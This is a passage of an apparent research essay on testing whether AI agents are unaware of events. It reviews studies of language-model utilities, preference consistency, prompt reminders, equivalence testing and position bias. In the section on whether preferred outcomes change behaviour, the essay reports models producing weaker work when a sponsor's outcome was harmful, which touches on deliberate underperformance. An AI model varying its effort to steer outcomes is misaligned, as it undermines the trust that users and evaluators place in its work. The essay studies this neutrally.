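Schipper's second caveat concerns testing the theory itself, which requires checking the agent's choices at every awareness level. Suppose a person has thought of neither lawsuits nor innovations. An experimenter could test the person, mention lawsuits, test again, mention innovations, and test a third time. That covers three of the four awareness levels. To reach the fourth, where the person has innovations in mind but not lawsuits, the experimenter would have to make the person unaware of lawsuits again. Schipper grants that people sometimes fail to think of things they thought of earlier, but he considers causing this systematically an insurmountable challenge.

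In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper suggests reading the model as an observer's beliefs about what the agent would choose at each state. He argues that most decision theorists already treat their axioms this way, as testable only in principle. This may satisfy a theorist, but an evaluator has to test an actual agent.

Random assignment partly solves the problem. An experimenter can mention lawsuits to one group, innovations to another and neither to a third, so nobody has to forget what they were told. Comparing the groups shows how awareness affects choices on average, but not whether any particular person was unaware.

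### Experiments with people

Charness and Sontuoso (2023), in *The Doors of Perception*, used random assignment to test whether merely asking people a question can change what they take into account. In each of ten rounds, 108 participants saw three coloured shapes in a column. Each picked one and earned $1.25 if an unseen partner had picked the same one. Before choosing, half of the participants had to estimate how likely others were to have noticed the objects' colours, shapes and order. All three attributes were in plain view, and the questions contained no hint about which object to pick.

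Participants chose the top object 40% of the time without the questions and 50% of the time with them. Charness and Sontuoso conclude that the questions made some people consider the order of the objects when they would otherwise have ignored it. The extra awareness did not help them match. The researchers calculated from the observed choices that two people who had not answered the questions would match 50.2% of the time, but only 44.6% of the time if one of them had answered.

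Participants may have already noticed the order and given it more weight after the question. Charness and Sontuoso reply that they asked about all three attributes in the same way, so participants could not have inferred from the questions that one mattered more. This is reasonable, but equal treatment may still favour whichever attribute people had thought about least. Either explanation is a problem for the null-event test, because a question with no useful information changed the share of choices going to the top object by ten percentage points, and a bet usually describes its event at least as plainly as the question described the order.

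Repeating a comparison after a discovery has another problem, because the discovery might change the agent's attitude to risk as well as its awareness. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested for this effect in 437 participants. In the first and third of three phases, participants were given the same 16 choices between a lottery and various sure payments, which showed roughly how much the lottery was worth to them. In the second phase, they faced a different lottery with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25.

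One group saw only the three highest prizes in the middle phase and had no reason to suspect there were others. When the lottery first paid $0 or $8, an on-screen notice announced the surprise. Ma and Schipper stated the odds as ratios between prizes, because percentages that added up to less than 100 would have revealed that some prizes were missing. Two other groups knew that some prizes were hidden, a fourth saw every prize but not all of the odds, and a control group saw all the prizes and odds.

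Exposure to unawareness did not significantly change how much participants valued the original lottery afterwards. This surprised the researchers, who had deliberately designed a weak test in which a positive finding would be strong evidence but a null finding would not. They measured attitudes to risk with a single lottery, and the hidden prizes were small and never negative. Many choices were also noisy, as only about a third of participants chose consistently in both the first and third phases.

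An earlier experiment by other economists found that people became more cautious after facing lotteries with hidden outcomes. Ma and Schipper suggest that participants may have suspected some outcomes were still hidden, because the later lotteries had fewer outcomes than the earlier ones. A result in Araujo and Piermont (2023), *Unawareness and risk taking*, fits this explanation. Exposure to unawareness alone did not change risk taking in their experiment, but participants with greater exposure were more risk averse when the later task had the same context as the earlier one than when it had a neutral description.

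A buyer who has just discovered one overlooked clause may similarly become wary of every contract from the same seller. If the buyer then turns against contract 1, general wariness could be the reason. The tester can check for this by offering a risky choice unrelated to lawsuits, both before and after the discovery.

Surprising people also makes them less useful as subjects in later experiments. Ma and Schipper planned to exclude everyone in the unawareness group from future experiments, because participants who had learned that the instructions left something out might not trust instructions again.

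### What a fresh context resets

One test need not make a language model suspicious in the next. The model's choices depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text it receives in the current session. A tester can therefore start each test in a new session, with the same weights and an empty context. To cover all four awareness levels in the example above, the tester can have one copy of the model read about lawsuits, a second about innovations, a third about both and a fourth about neither. This is an inference from how language models work, not an experimental finding.

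If the inference is right, a fresh context eases Schipper's second obstacle, the need to make an agent unaware again. The first obstacle remains because every copy must still read a bet before choosing, and the description can bring the event to mind within that session.

A fresh context can undo a reminder, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, such as the concept of a lawsuit. Undoing the reminder may be enough for an evaluator, since language models rarely lack the relevant concept. Some agents keep notes between sessions or can find files that an earlier session left behind, so the tester has to restore those to their earlier state too. If a developer later trains the model on transcripts of the test, a new session won't remove what the model learned about the event.

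Fresh contexts also let the choice cycle occur more than once. If each comparison takes place in its own session, every copy starts out unaware, and reading contract h in one session cannot affect the choice between f and g in another. Copies will choose f over g, g over h and h over f however often the tester repeats the comparisons, which could look like a lasting inconsistency in the model's preferences. To find the cause, the tester can offer f and g to some copies at the start of a session and to others after they have read h. If copies with the same context choose the same way, any difference between the two groups' choices is due to reading h.

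### What a reminder does to a language model

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) measured how much a sentence in the prompt can change what language models take into account. The experiments, run in November 2026, use short stories about time travel in which an agent may read several records and then travel back once to change the past. Under one rule, reading a record only gives information. Under another, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading a record can make a needed change impossible.

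In one story, a dance can take place only if someone loaded a dragon head onto a van and the troupe goes to the correct gate. There is a 30% chance that the head was loaded, and the agent can go back and load it. A parade notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head is still in the hall. The agent should read the notice, ignore the photo and load the head, which guarantees success. If it looks at the photo first, there is a 70% chance that it will see the head in the hall, and then it can no longer load the head.

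Thirty of the 60 stories contain a trap of this kind, a record that the agent should not read. Zhang ran each model 12 times on each story and tried several additions to the prompt. One was a sentence after the rule saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. Another was the same reminder under every record, including the harmless ones. A third was a note under each record that named what reading it would lock. The table shows how often each model read the trap record.

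| Model | Rule only | One reminder | Reminder on every record | Note naming what each record locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

The reminder follows from the rule, so it gave the models no new information. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, a single reminder still removed between a third and a half of the trap reads, and a reminder on every record removed most of them. Sonnet's success rate rose from 67% with the rule alone to 91% with a reminder on every record, the same rate as the best possible policy. None of the additions helped GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

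These three models understood the rule. When a trap record showed that a change they needed was now impossible, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it in about two fifths of such cases, but nearly always said that the change would fail. Yet all three often failed to apply the rule before reading a record, so mentioning an event somewhere in a long prompt does not necessarily make a model take it into account.

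A bet may have a stronger effect than a passing mention, because its terms appear beside the options. The most effective reminders also appeared beside the records the model was choosing between, but Zhang did not determine whether their position or their repetition made the difference.

An agent may read a trap record even when it is aware of the consequence. In a story about a grandfather's calligraphy scrolls, Haiku calculated that travelling back at once would succeed about 60% of the time. It also noted that if the photo showed the scrolls unframed, the task would fail whatever it did. It then looked at the photo, although the chance of a favourable one was only 30%, without comparing the two figures. Some of the reminders' effect may therefore come from better reasoning about a consequence the agent already knows.

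The wording of the rule also mattered. When Zhang paraphrased it without changing its content, Sonnet's rate of trap reads rose from 56% to 77%, while Luna's fell from 39% to 25%. A tester who poses the same bet in two wordings could see differences this large from the wording alone.

### Placing the stakes outside the question

A tester can avoid prompting the agent by leaving the event out of the question and putting the stakes somewhere the agent may come across them. Suppose a software agent must choose between two storage services. Service A keeps every copy of a file in one region, and service B keeps copies in two, so A loses the files in a regional outage. The tester wants to know whether the agent has outages in mind. The ratings below come from reasoning, not measurement.

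| Where the agent can find the stakes | Risk of bringing outages to mind | Certainty that the agent has read them |
|---|---|---|
| In the question: "A loses the files in an outage" | High | High |
| In the fine print of an attached contract | Moderate | Moderate: the text is in the context, but the agent may pass over it |
| In the documentation of each service's upload tool | Moderate if the agent reads it | Lower: the agent may never open it |
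| Only in how the services behave | Low until an outage happens | Lowest: there is nothing to read |

Making the stakes less conspicuous makes the test less likely to make the agent aware, but more likely to report an aware agent as unaware. An agent that never reads the fine print will be indifferent between the services even if it is aware of outages. This cannot happen in Schipper's theory, because an agent always knows what an act yields in every state of its own space.

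Tool documentation may be a particularly unreliable place to state the stakes. Zhang suggests, but has not tested, that a reminder might work better in a tool's description than in the general instructions. But Zhang also cites a benchmark by Kovalenko and Redchych in which hints about a function's effects, placed in its documentation, made no measurable difference, and work by Engländer and colleagues, who found that agents often come across useful information and do not use it. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that the contents affected its choice.

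A better check is to put a familiar stake, such as a surcharge, in the clause next to the one about outages. If the agent avoids the service with the surcharge, it has probably read that part of the contract, though it may have searched the text only for prices. Asking the agent about the outage clause afterwards is less helpful, because the agent still has the contract in its context and can look up the answer.

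When the payoffs depend only on how the services behave, the agent has to know or infer them. If it watches an outage destroy some files, it will learn the payoffs, but it will also have outages in mind. The tester can instead rely on what the model learned in training, and check this by asking a separate copy, in a fresh context, which service would lose files in an outage. A correct answer shows that the model can work out the payoffs, and the copy under test never sees the question.

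An inconspicuous clause can also backfire, because a model that suspects a test may search the contract for hidden terms and find a clause it would have missed in ordinary work.

With fresh copies of the agent, the tester can use several of these methods in turn, starting with the least explicit. If copies choose B when the stakes depend only on how the services behave, they had outages in mind without prompting. If they react to the surcharge but not to the outage clause, and start choosing B only when the question mentions outages, the question probably made them aware. If they remain indifferent even then, the tester no longer has to worry that the test created awareness, but still has to rule out other reasons for the indifference.

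## Do language models choose as if they had a stable utility?

An agent might ignore both stakes because it is unaware of the event, or because it has no stable preference between the prizes. The null-event test can use a single pair of prizes only because Schipper's conditions ensure that the agent has the same scale of value and the same beliefs in all three comparisons. Since early 2025, several research groups have looked for such a scale in language models. Much of the apparent conflict between their results disappears if we separate three claims.

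- Fit: a model's answers to one kind of question fit a single ranking.
- Transfer: the ranking stays the same when the question or its setting changes.
- Influence: the ranking affects what the model does when its task is not to compare outcomes.

A utility function that fits a model's stated choices may not predict its choices in other settings, and the preferences it describes may not affect what the model does. For example, a software agent might always answer that it would rather keep backups than save disk space, but still delete the backups when asked to tidy a disk.

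### Choices from pairs

The best-known evidence for fit comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

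A ranking requires preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No utility can represent the choices of an agent that prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A trader could charge this agent a small fee for each swap and, after three swaps, leave it with its original contract and less money. The buyer who discovered lawsuits halfway through a test went through such a cycle once, but an intransitive agent would repeat it indefinitely. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

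Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a random utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome o as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the two means are equal, each outcome wins half the time. If they differ by as much as the square root in the denominator, the better outcome wins 84% of the time. The larger the language model, the more accurately this formula predicted its choices.

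Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models value a gamble at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. Some gambles stated the odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others left the model to estimate them, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the result depends on which Democrat wins. For both kinds, more capable models' valuations were closer to expected utility. The gambles without stated odds are more relevant to the null-event test, because a contract doesn't state how likely a lawsuit is. But neither kind tests state independence, the condition that the agent's preference between two prizes is the same whether or not the lawsuit happens.

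In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The outcomes were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. They fitted a separate utility for each model and type of outcome, then used it to predict choices they had left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case. This is strong evidence of a good fit, although the average probably includes many easy pairs whose outcomes are far apart in the ranking.

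Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in financial choices. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model's first two choices implied a third, it made the implied choice at least 85.7% of the time, and four models always did.

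The strength of these preferences was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Their index equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The average index ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A tester should therefore offer two contracts at a time, because showing all three at once could change how strongly the model prefers one to another.

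### Choices from budgets

Economists also test consistency by letting an agent divide a budget among several goods. Suppose an agent has 10 credits a day to spend on storage and computing time.

| Day | Price of storage | Price of computing | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 storage, 4 computing | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 storage, 2 computing | 8 |

On day 1, the agent could have bought its day 2 bundle for 8 credits with 2 left over, so it apparently prefers the day 1 bundle. By the same reasoning, its day 2 choice shows that it prefers the day 2 bundle. This contradiction violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles between two bundles. The generalised axiom rules out cycles of any length, such as preferring a first bundle to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

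*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) summarises a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which states that a set of purchases fits some continuous utility that increases with the amount of each good if and only if the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. An observer can therefore establish that such a utility exists without guessing its shape.

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far choices are from being consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends it as one way to score AI systems. The index counts a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost less than a given fraction of the budget, and its value is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In the example that fraction is 0.8, so the agent behaves as if it wasted up to 20% of its budget. The index can miss violations when the rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the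 chosen one.

Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier experiments of this kind found language models fairly rational, but in only a handful of scenarios. An index like Afriat's could help a tester choose the size of the stakes, since an agent that wastes a fifth of its budget may also ignore stakes worth that much.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Mazeika and colleagues treat the inconsistencies left over from their fit as random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that interpretation on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two cities has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

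The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, a version of transitivity for choices that vary. Let p(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then

p(A, C) ≥ max{p(A, B), p(B, C)}.

For example, an agent that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 55% would violate the condition, even though the agent would still choose A more often than C.

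Some models' choices formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues calculated how large such violations of transitivity should be if each model had a single ranking plus noise. The actual violations were significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. Models remained significantly intransitive when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

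This calculation assumes the same noise for every item, but the formula of Mazeika and colleagues allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Unequal noise alone can cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose C is slightly worse than B on average but much noisier. A might then beat B 92% of the time but beat C only 54%. But unequal noise cannot explain the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time under the formula.

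Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it follows the ranking A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

The researchers fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs they had left out. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. The number of rankings varied by task as well as by model. Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could be mistaken for a mixture.

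Several rankings can reflect confusion about a fact rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among 50 US cities in two of its rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main one. The null-event test depends on beliefs as well as values, so an agent whose beliefs differ between runs is also a concern.

The test can still work when an agent's choices come from a mixture of rankings. Suppose every ranking puts prize x above prize y, but each comes with a different belief about the lawsuit. In one comparison, the tester offers a bonus for accepting the worse prize if there is a lawsuit, and in another, for accepting it if there is none. Each bonus is smaller than half the stake. For an aware agent that maximises expected utility, at least one of the two stakes is worth more than the bonus, whatever the agent believes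 in that run. So if the mixture stays the same, the agent will refuse the bonus in at least half the runs of one comparison or the other. Rankings that disagree about the prizes are a bigger problem, because if half favour x and half favour y, their reactions to a stake can cancel out. But they will also cancel out in the positive control, so the tester will know that something is wrong.

### Changing the setting

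Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings held up under rewording, translation and the addition of unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, giving five models choices between 50 outcomes either as a plain question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason before they answered.

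The overall order barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings (1 means an identical order). But in the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. In the plain question, news article and Reddit post settings, it did so for none.

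The relative sizes of the utilities changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money is worth as much as one life. For the typical pair, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Only the Reddit setting produced utility rankings that differed more from the rest than the plain question's did, so the plain question was not a neutral average of the other settings.

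A separate experiment on rankings of countries helps explain why rewording made so little difference. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, but paraphrasing did so in only 3 of 30. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user wants. For example, a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would say. An evaluator who can observe only choices would see the same result in either case.

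### Asking for the same value in two ways

An agent that acts for a user needs to judge how much the user values things. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models make these judgements consistently. Each model read a description of a person's preferences and answered questions about what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The results therefore concern a model's estimates of someone else's utility and do not directly show its own preferences.

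Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for flight x and $360 for flight y, and both cost $250. Flight y is then the better offer by $60, so its price would have to rise by $60 before the person was indifferent between the two. If the researchers ask the model for that price increase and it answers $20, no single pair of dollar values for the flights fits all its answers.

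Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the set of values that came closest to the average answers. For five of the six models, no single set of values accounted for all the answers in any of the nine combinations of personal description and type of purchase. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four of the nine. Even with the best-fitting values, the average error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so the type of purchase may not be the only reason for the larger errors.

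The inconsistency was mostly about amounts. The two ways of asking gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. The analysis also assumes that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. This may not hold for someone on a tight budget, because each further dollar spent matters more than the last.

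### Stated and revealed preferences

People's stated preferences can differ from the preferences their choices reveal. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in language models, using 23 general questions and a set of scenarios for each. One question asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The matching scenarios asked the model to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer.

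For each question, the researchers compared how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, and some differences may not be real contradictions. For example, one question asked whether people value looks over money in a partner, and the scenarios asked the model to play "Peter" or "Kate" and choose a partner. A model can believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the partner with the higher income.

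The "revealed" preferences in this experiment are also answers to hypothetical questions, as is most of the evidence for a stable utility. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as asking for stated preferences. These answers don't show what a model will do when it has work to complete.

### Whether preferred outcomes change behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities influence a model's answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence of influence, but the models were still only answering questions about what they would choose.

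Zhou and Ackerman tested influence more directly by asking their seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better, without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

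The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
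| Appeal to do excellent work against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class [writer]" against "a skilled [writer]" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could do better work when the prompt asked for it, but offering them an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. The result for harmful outcomes suggests that they did not ignore the text about the sponsor. They may, however, have learned in training to avoid helping harmful causes, which is different from weighing outcomes by utility. The models may also have doubted the sponsor's promise or thought that extra effort would hardly improve their chances. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations from a lack of motivation.

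Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted utility may therefore predict some actions and not others.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' test answers with their actions in games. They gave three models 15 standard tests of how much someone cares about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games with a scripted partner. In one, players contribute to a common good; in another, they must contribute enough to prevent a shared loss; in the third, they decide how much of a shared resource to use.

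All three models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's in the standard tests, but gave almost all the weight to their own in the games. Abels and colleagues also used the test answers to predict choices in the final round, when no model had to plan ahead. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

The models' choices in the games did show some stability, because a utility and a set of decision habits fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. So the standard tests may have failed to measure preferences that affect the models' actions. Some preferences still varied between games. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the average weight on the environment should have been 1. It was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

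### How much stability the null-event test needs

The null-event test requires a stable utility to fit only a few of the agent's choices. The agent must prefer the better prize to the worse one, and a single utility and set of beliefs must explain its reactions to the two stakes. The test does not require a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes.

The test also needs preferences to transfer, but only to a limited extent. The same preferences must determine choices in the positive control and in the two comparisons with stakes, so all three should use the same kind of question, setting and number of options. The preferences do not have to stay the same between a tool-using task and a school essay.

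Small changes in the strength of a preference weaken the test without ruining it. Suppose the difference between the prizes is worth 20 to the agent in one comparison but 2.47 times less, or about 8.1, in the other. If the agent's beliefs stay the same, the larger of its two reactions is at least

(20 × 8.1) / (20 + 8.1) ≈ 5.8.

This is smaller than the 10 that a stable stake would guarantee, but the tester may still be able to detect it. The factor of 2.47 comes from the exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured across different settings, so the change within one setting should usually be smaller.

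Mixing different kinds of question is riskier. Suppose a tester asks what a $500 hotel room is worth with and without some feature, and uses the difference to set the stake. The tester then measures the agent's reaction by asking how much compensation would make two offers equal. If the two methods disagree by $100, or 20% of the price, that could hide the guaranteed reaction to any stake below $200.

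If an evaluator only wants to know how a model answers hypothetical choices, its answers are enough. But to find out whether an agent has outages in mind while it sets up storage, the evaluator needs stakes that can affect what the agent does during that task. If the evaluator promised to fund a good cause when the agent did excellent work, and measured the quality of the work, even an aware agent might not react. The positive control would then fail too, so the evaluator could draw no conclusion about awareness. The evaluator would do better to attach the stakes to the services themselves and observe which one the agent chooses.

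A utility that is stable only within one format and domain can therefore be enough to support a conclusion about that format and domain. Suppose an agent setting up storage reliably chooses to keep files rather than lose them when the result is certain, but ignores the same stakes when they depend on an outage. If the other assumptions hold, the agent was unaware of outages during that task. It might still think of them when writing a report on storage risks, just as a buyer may think of lawsuits when talking to a lawyer but not when buying a firm. A tester cannot use a questionnaire about the value of files as the positive control for a storage task, because the agent may value files differently in the two settings.

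The test requires the agent's beliefs, as well as its values, to stay the same across the comparisons. The studies of utility provide little evidence about whether beliefs do, and DeepSeek's changing estimates of Denver's population suggest that they might not.

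## What evidence would show that an agent is indifferent?

A positive result in the null-event test is two findings of no difference, one for each stake. Most statistical tests are designed to detect a difference, and failing to detect one does not show that there is none.

Suppose an aware but erratic agent chooses the better contract 60% of the time in both comparisons, and the tester observes 50 choices in each. With a conventional test at the 5% level, the tester finds a preference only if the agent picks the same contract at least 33 times. This agent picks the better contract that often in only about 24% of samples. The tester therefore finds no preference in either comparison about 58% of the time, and would wrongly call the agent unaware that often if they took this result as proof of indifference.

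Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result. Such a result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. The study may have been too small to detect one.

### Testing for equivalence

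No procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without observing every case. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference as large as a margin, which the tester sets in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. The tester must reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in one direction and the hypothesis that it is at least that large in the other, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

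Lakens applies the method to a claim that exposure to organic food makes people's moral judgements harsher. In a replication, judgements averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale for 95 people in a control group and 5.22 for 89 people exposed to organic food. Using a margin of 0.384 points, Lakens rejected effects at least that large in either direction.

The null-event test measures how often the agent chooses the better act when half the choices list it first and half list it second. An indifferent agent should choose it 50% of the time. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, which have the following meanings in this test.

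| Does the 95% interval include 50%? | Is the 90% interval inside the margin? | Meaning for one stake |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any reaction is smaller than the margin |
| No | No | The agent reacts, perhaps strongly |
| No | Yes | The agent reacts, but by less than the margin |
| Yes | No | Undetermined: the tester needs more choices |

A clear positive result requires the first outcome for both stakes. The third outcome is harder to interpret, because a fully unaware agent should not react at all. The wording might cause a small reaction, or the agent might suspect it has missed something.

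### Sample size and margin

Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, uses a formula that simplifies when the agent's true rate is exactly 50%. The number of choices needed per comparison is then

n = ¼ × [(z₁ + z₂) / δ]²,

where δ is the margin. For a 5% error rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the agent really is indifferent), z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. A margin of 5 percentage points needs about 857 choices, and a margin of 10 points about 215.

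Both comparisons must succeed, so if they are independent and each has 80% power, an indifferent agent passes both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Raising this to 80% requires about 89% power in each comparison, which takes 1,065 choices at a margin of 5 points or 267 at a margin of 10. The error rate doesn't need adjusting for the second comparison. If an aware agent must react to at least one stake by the margin or more, a false positive occurs only when the tester misses that reaction, which happens at most 5% of the time.

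These numbers assume independent choices. If a model always gives its most likely answer, asking it the same question 857 times produces only one independent observation. Buchanan and Foster avoided repeated sampling with open-weight models by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model's internal scores. That gives an exact figure for one prompt but doesn't show whether the result holds for other products, prices and wordings, so it is better to vary the cases than to repeat one.

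The tester should set the margin before seeing the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example, in which patients with back pain report feeling slightly better once their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. In the null-event test, the theory provides a starting point, since an aware agent must value at least one of the two stakes at half the full stake or more. The positive control, in which the agent chooses between the two prizes for certain, shows how often the agent acts on the full stake. Under the random utility formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, and with equal noise in every comparison, a control rate of c implies that an aware agent chooses the better act at a rate of at least

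Φ(½ Φ⁻¹(c))

for one of the two stakes. The table applies this to four control rates.

| Better prize chosen in the control | Minimum rate for one stake if aware | Largest usable margin | Choices per comparison (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points | 857 |
| 69% | 60% | 10 points | 215 |
| 90% | 74% | 24 points | 38 |
| 98% | 85% | 35 points | 18 |

Larger stakes can therefore let the test use far fewer trials, provided that they affect the agent's choices. The last two rows are optimistic, because a conditional clause is harder to read than a plain price and may produce noisier choices. A tester whose agent passes the control 98% of the time might still use a margin of 10 points.

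### Always choosing the first option

An agent that must answer "A" or "B" can't say that it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models express indifference by giving the same letter whichever option comes first. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. On uncertain comparisons, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Across many models, counting these same-letter answers as an even split between the two options made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

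The improved fit shows that these answers do not reflect strong preferences, but it does not show that GPT-4o values $3,000 and a car equally. A model with a slight preference for the car and a stronger bias towards "A" would give the same answers, and the switch could have come anywhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias in seven open-weight models. They presented pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, regardless of which portfolio was there.

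| Portfolios on offer | Same position chosen in both orders | Average strength of preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One is better on both return and risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return, the other a lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| The fitted utility rates them as equal | 42% | 1.8 |

Position decided none of the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio was better on both counts, which makes such pairs a good model for a positive control. By Buchanan and Foster's own figures, position also decided one in seven of the real trade-offs, which contradicts their claim that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and so has no economic consequence. The models also had preferences between portfolios with equal fitted utility. After the researchers removed the effect of position, the log-odds were 1.8, so a typical model favoured one of the two by about six to one.

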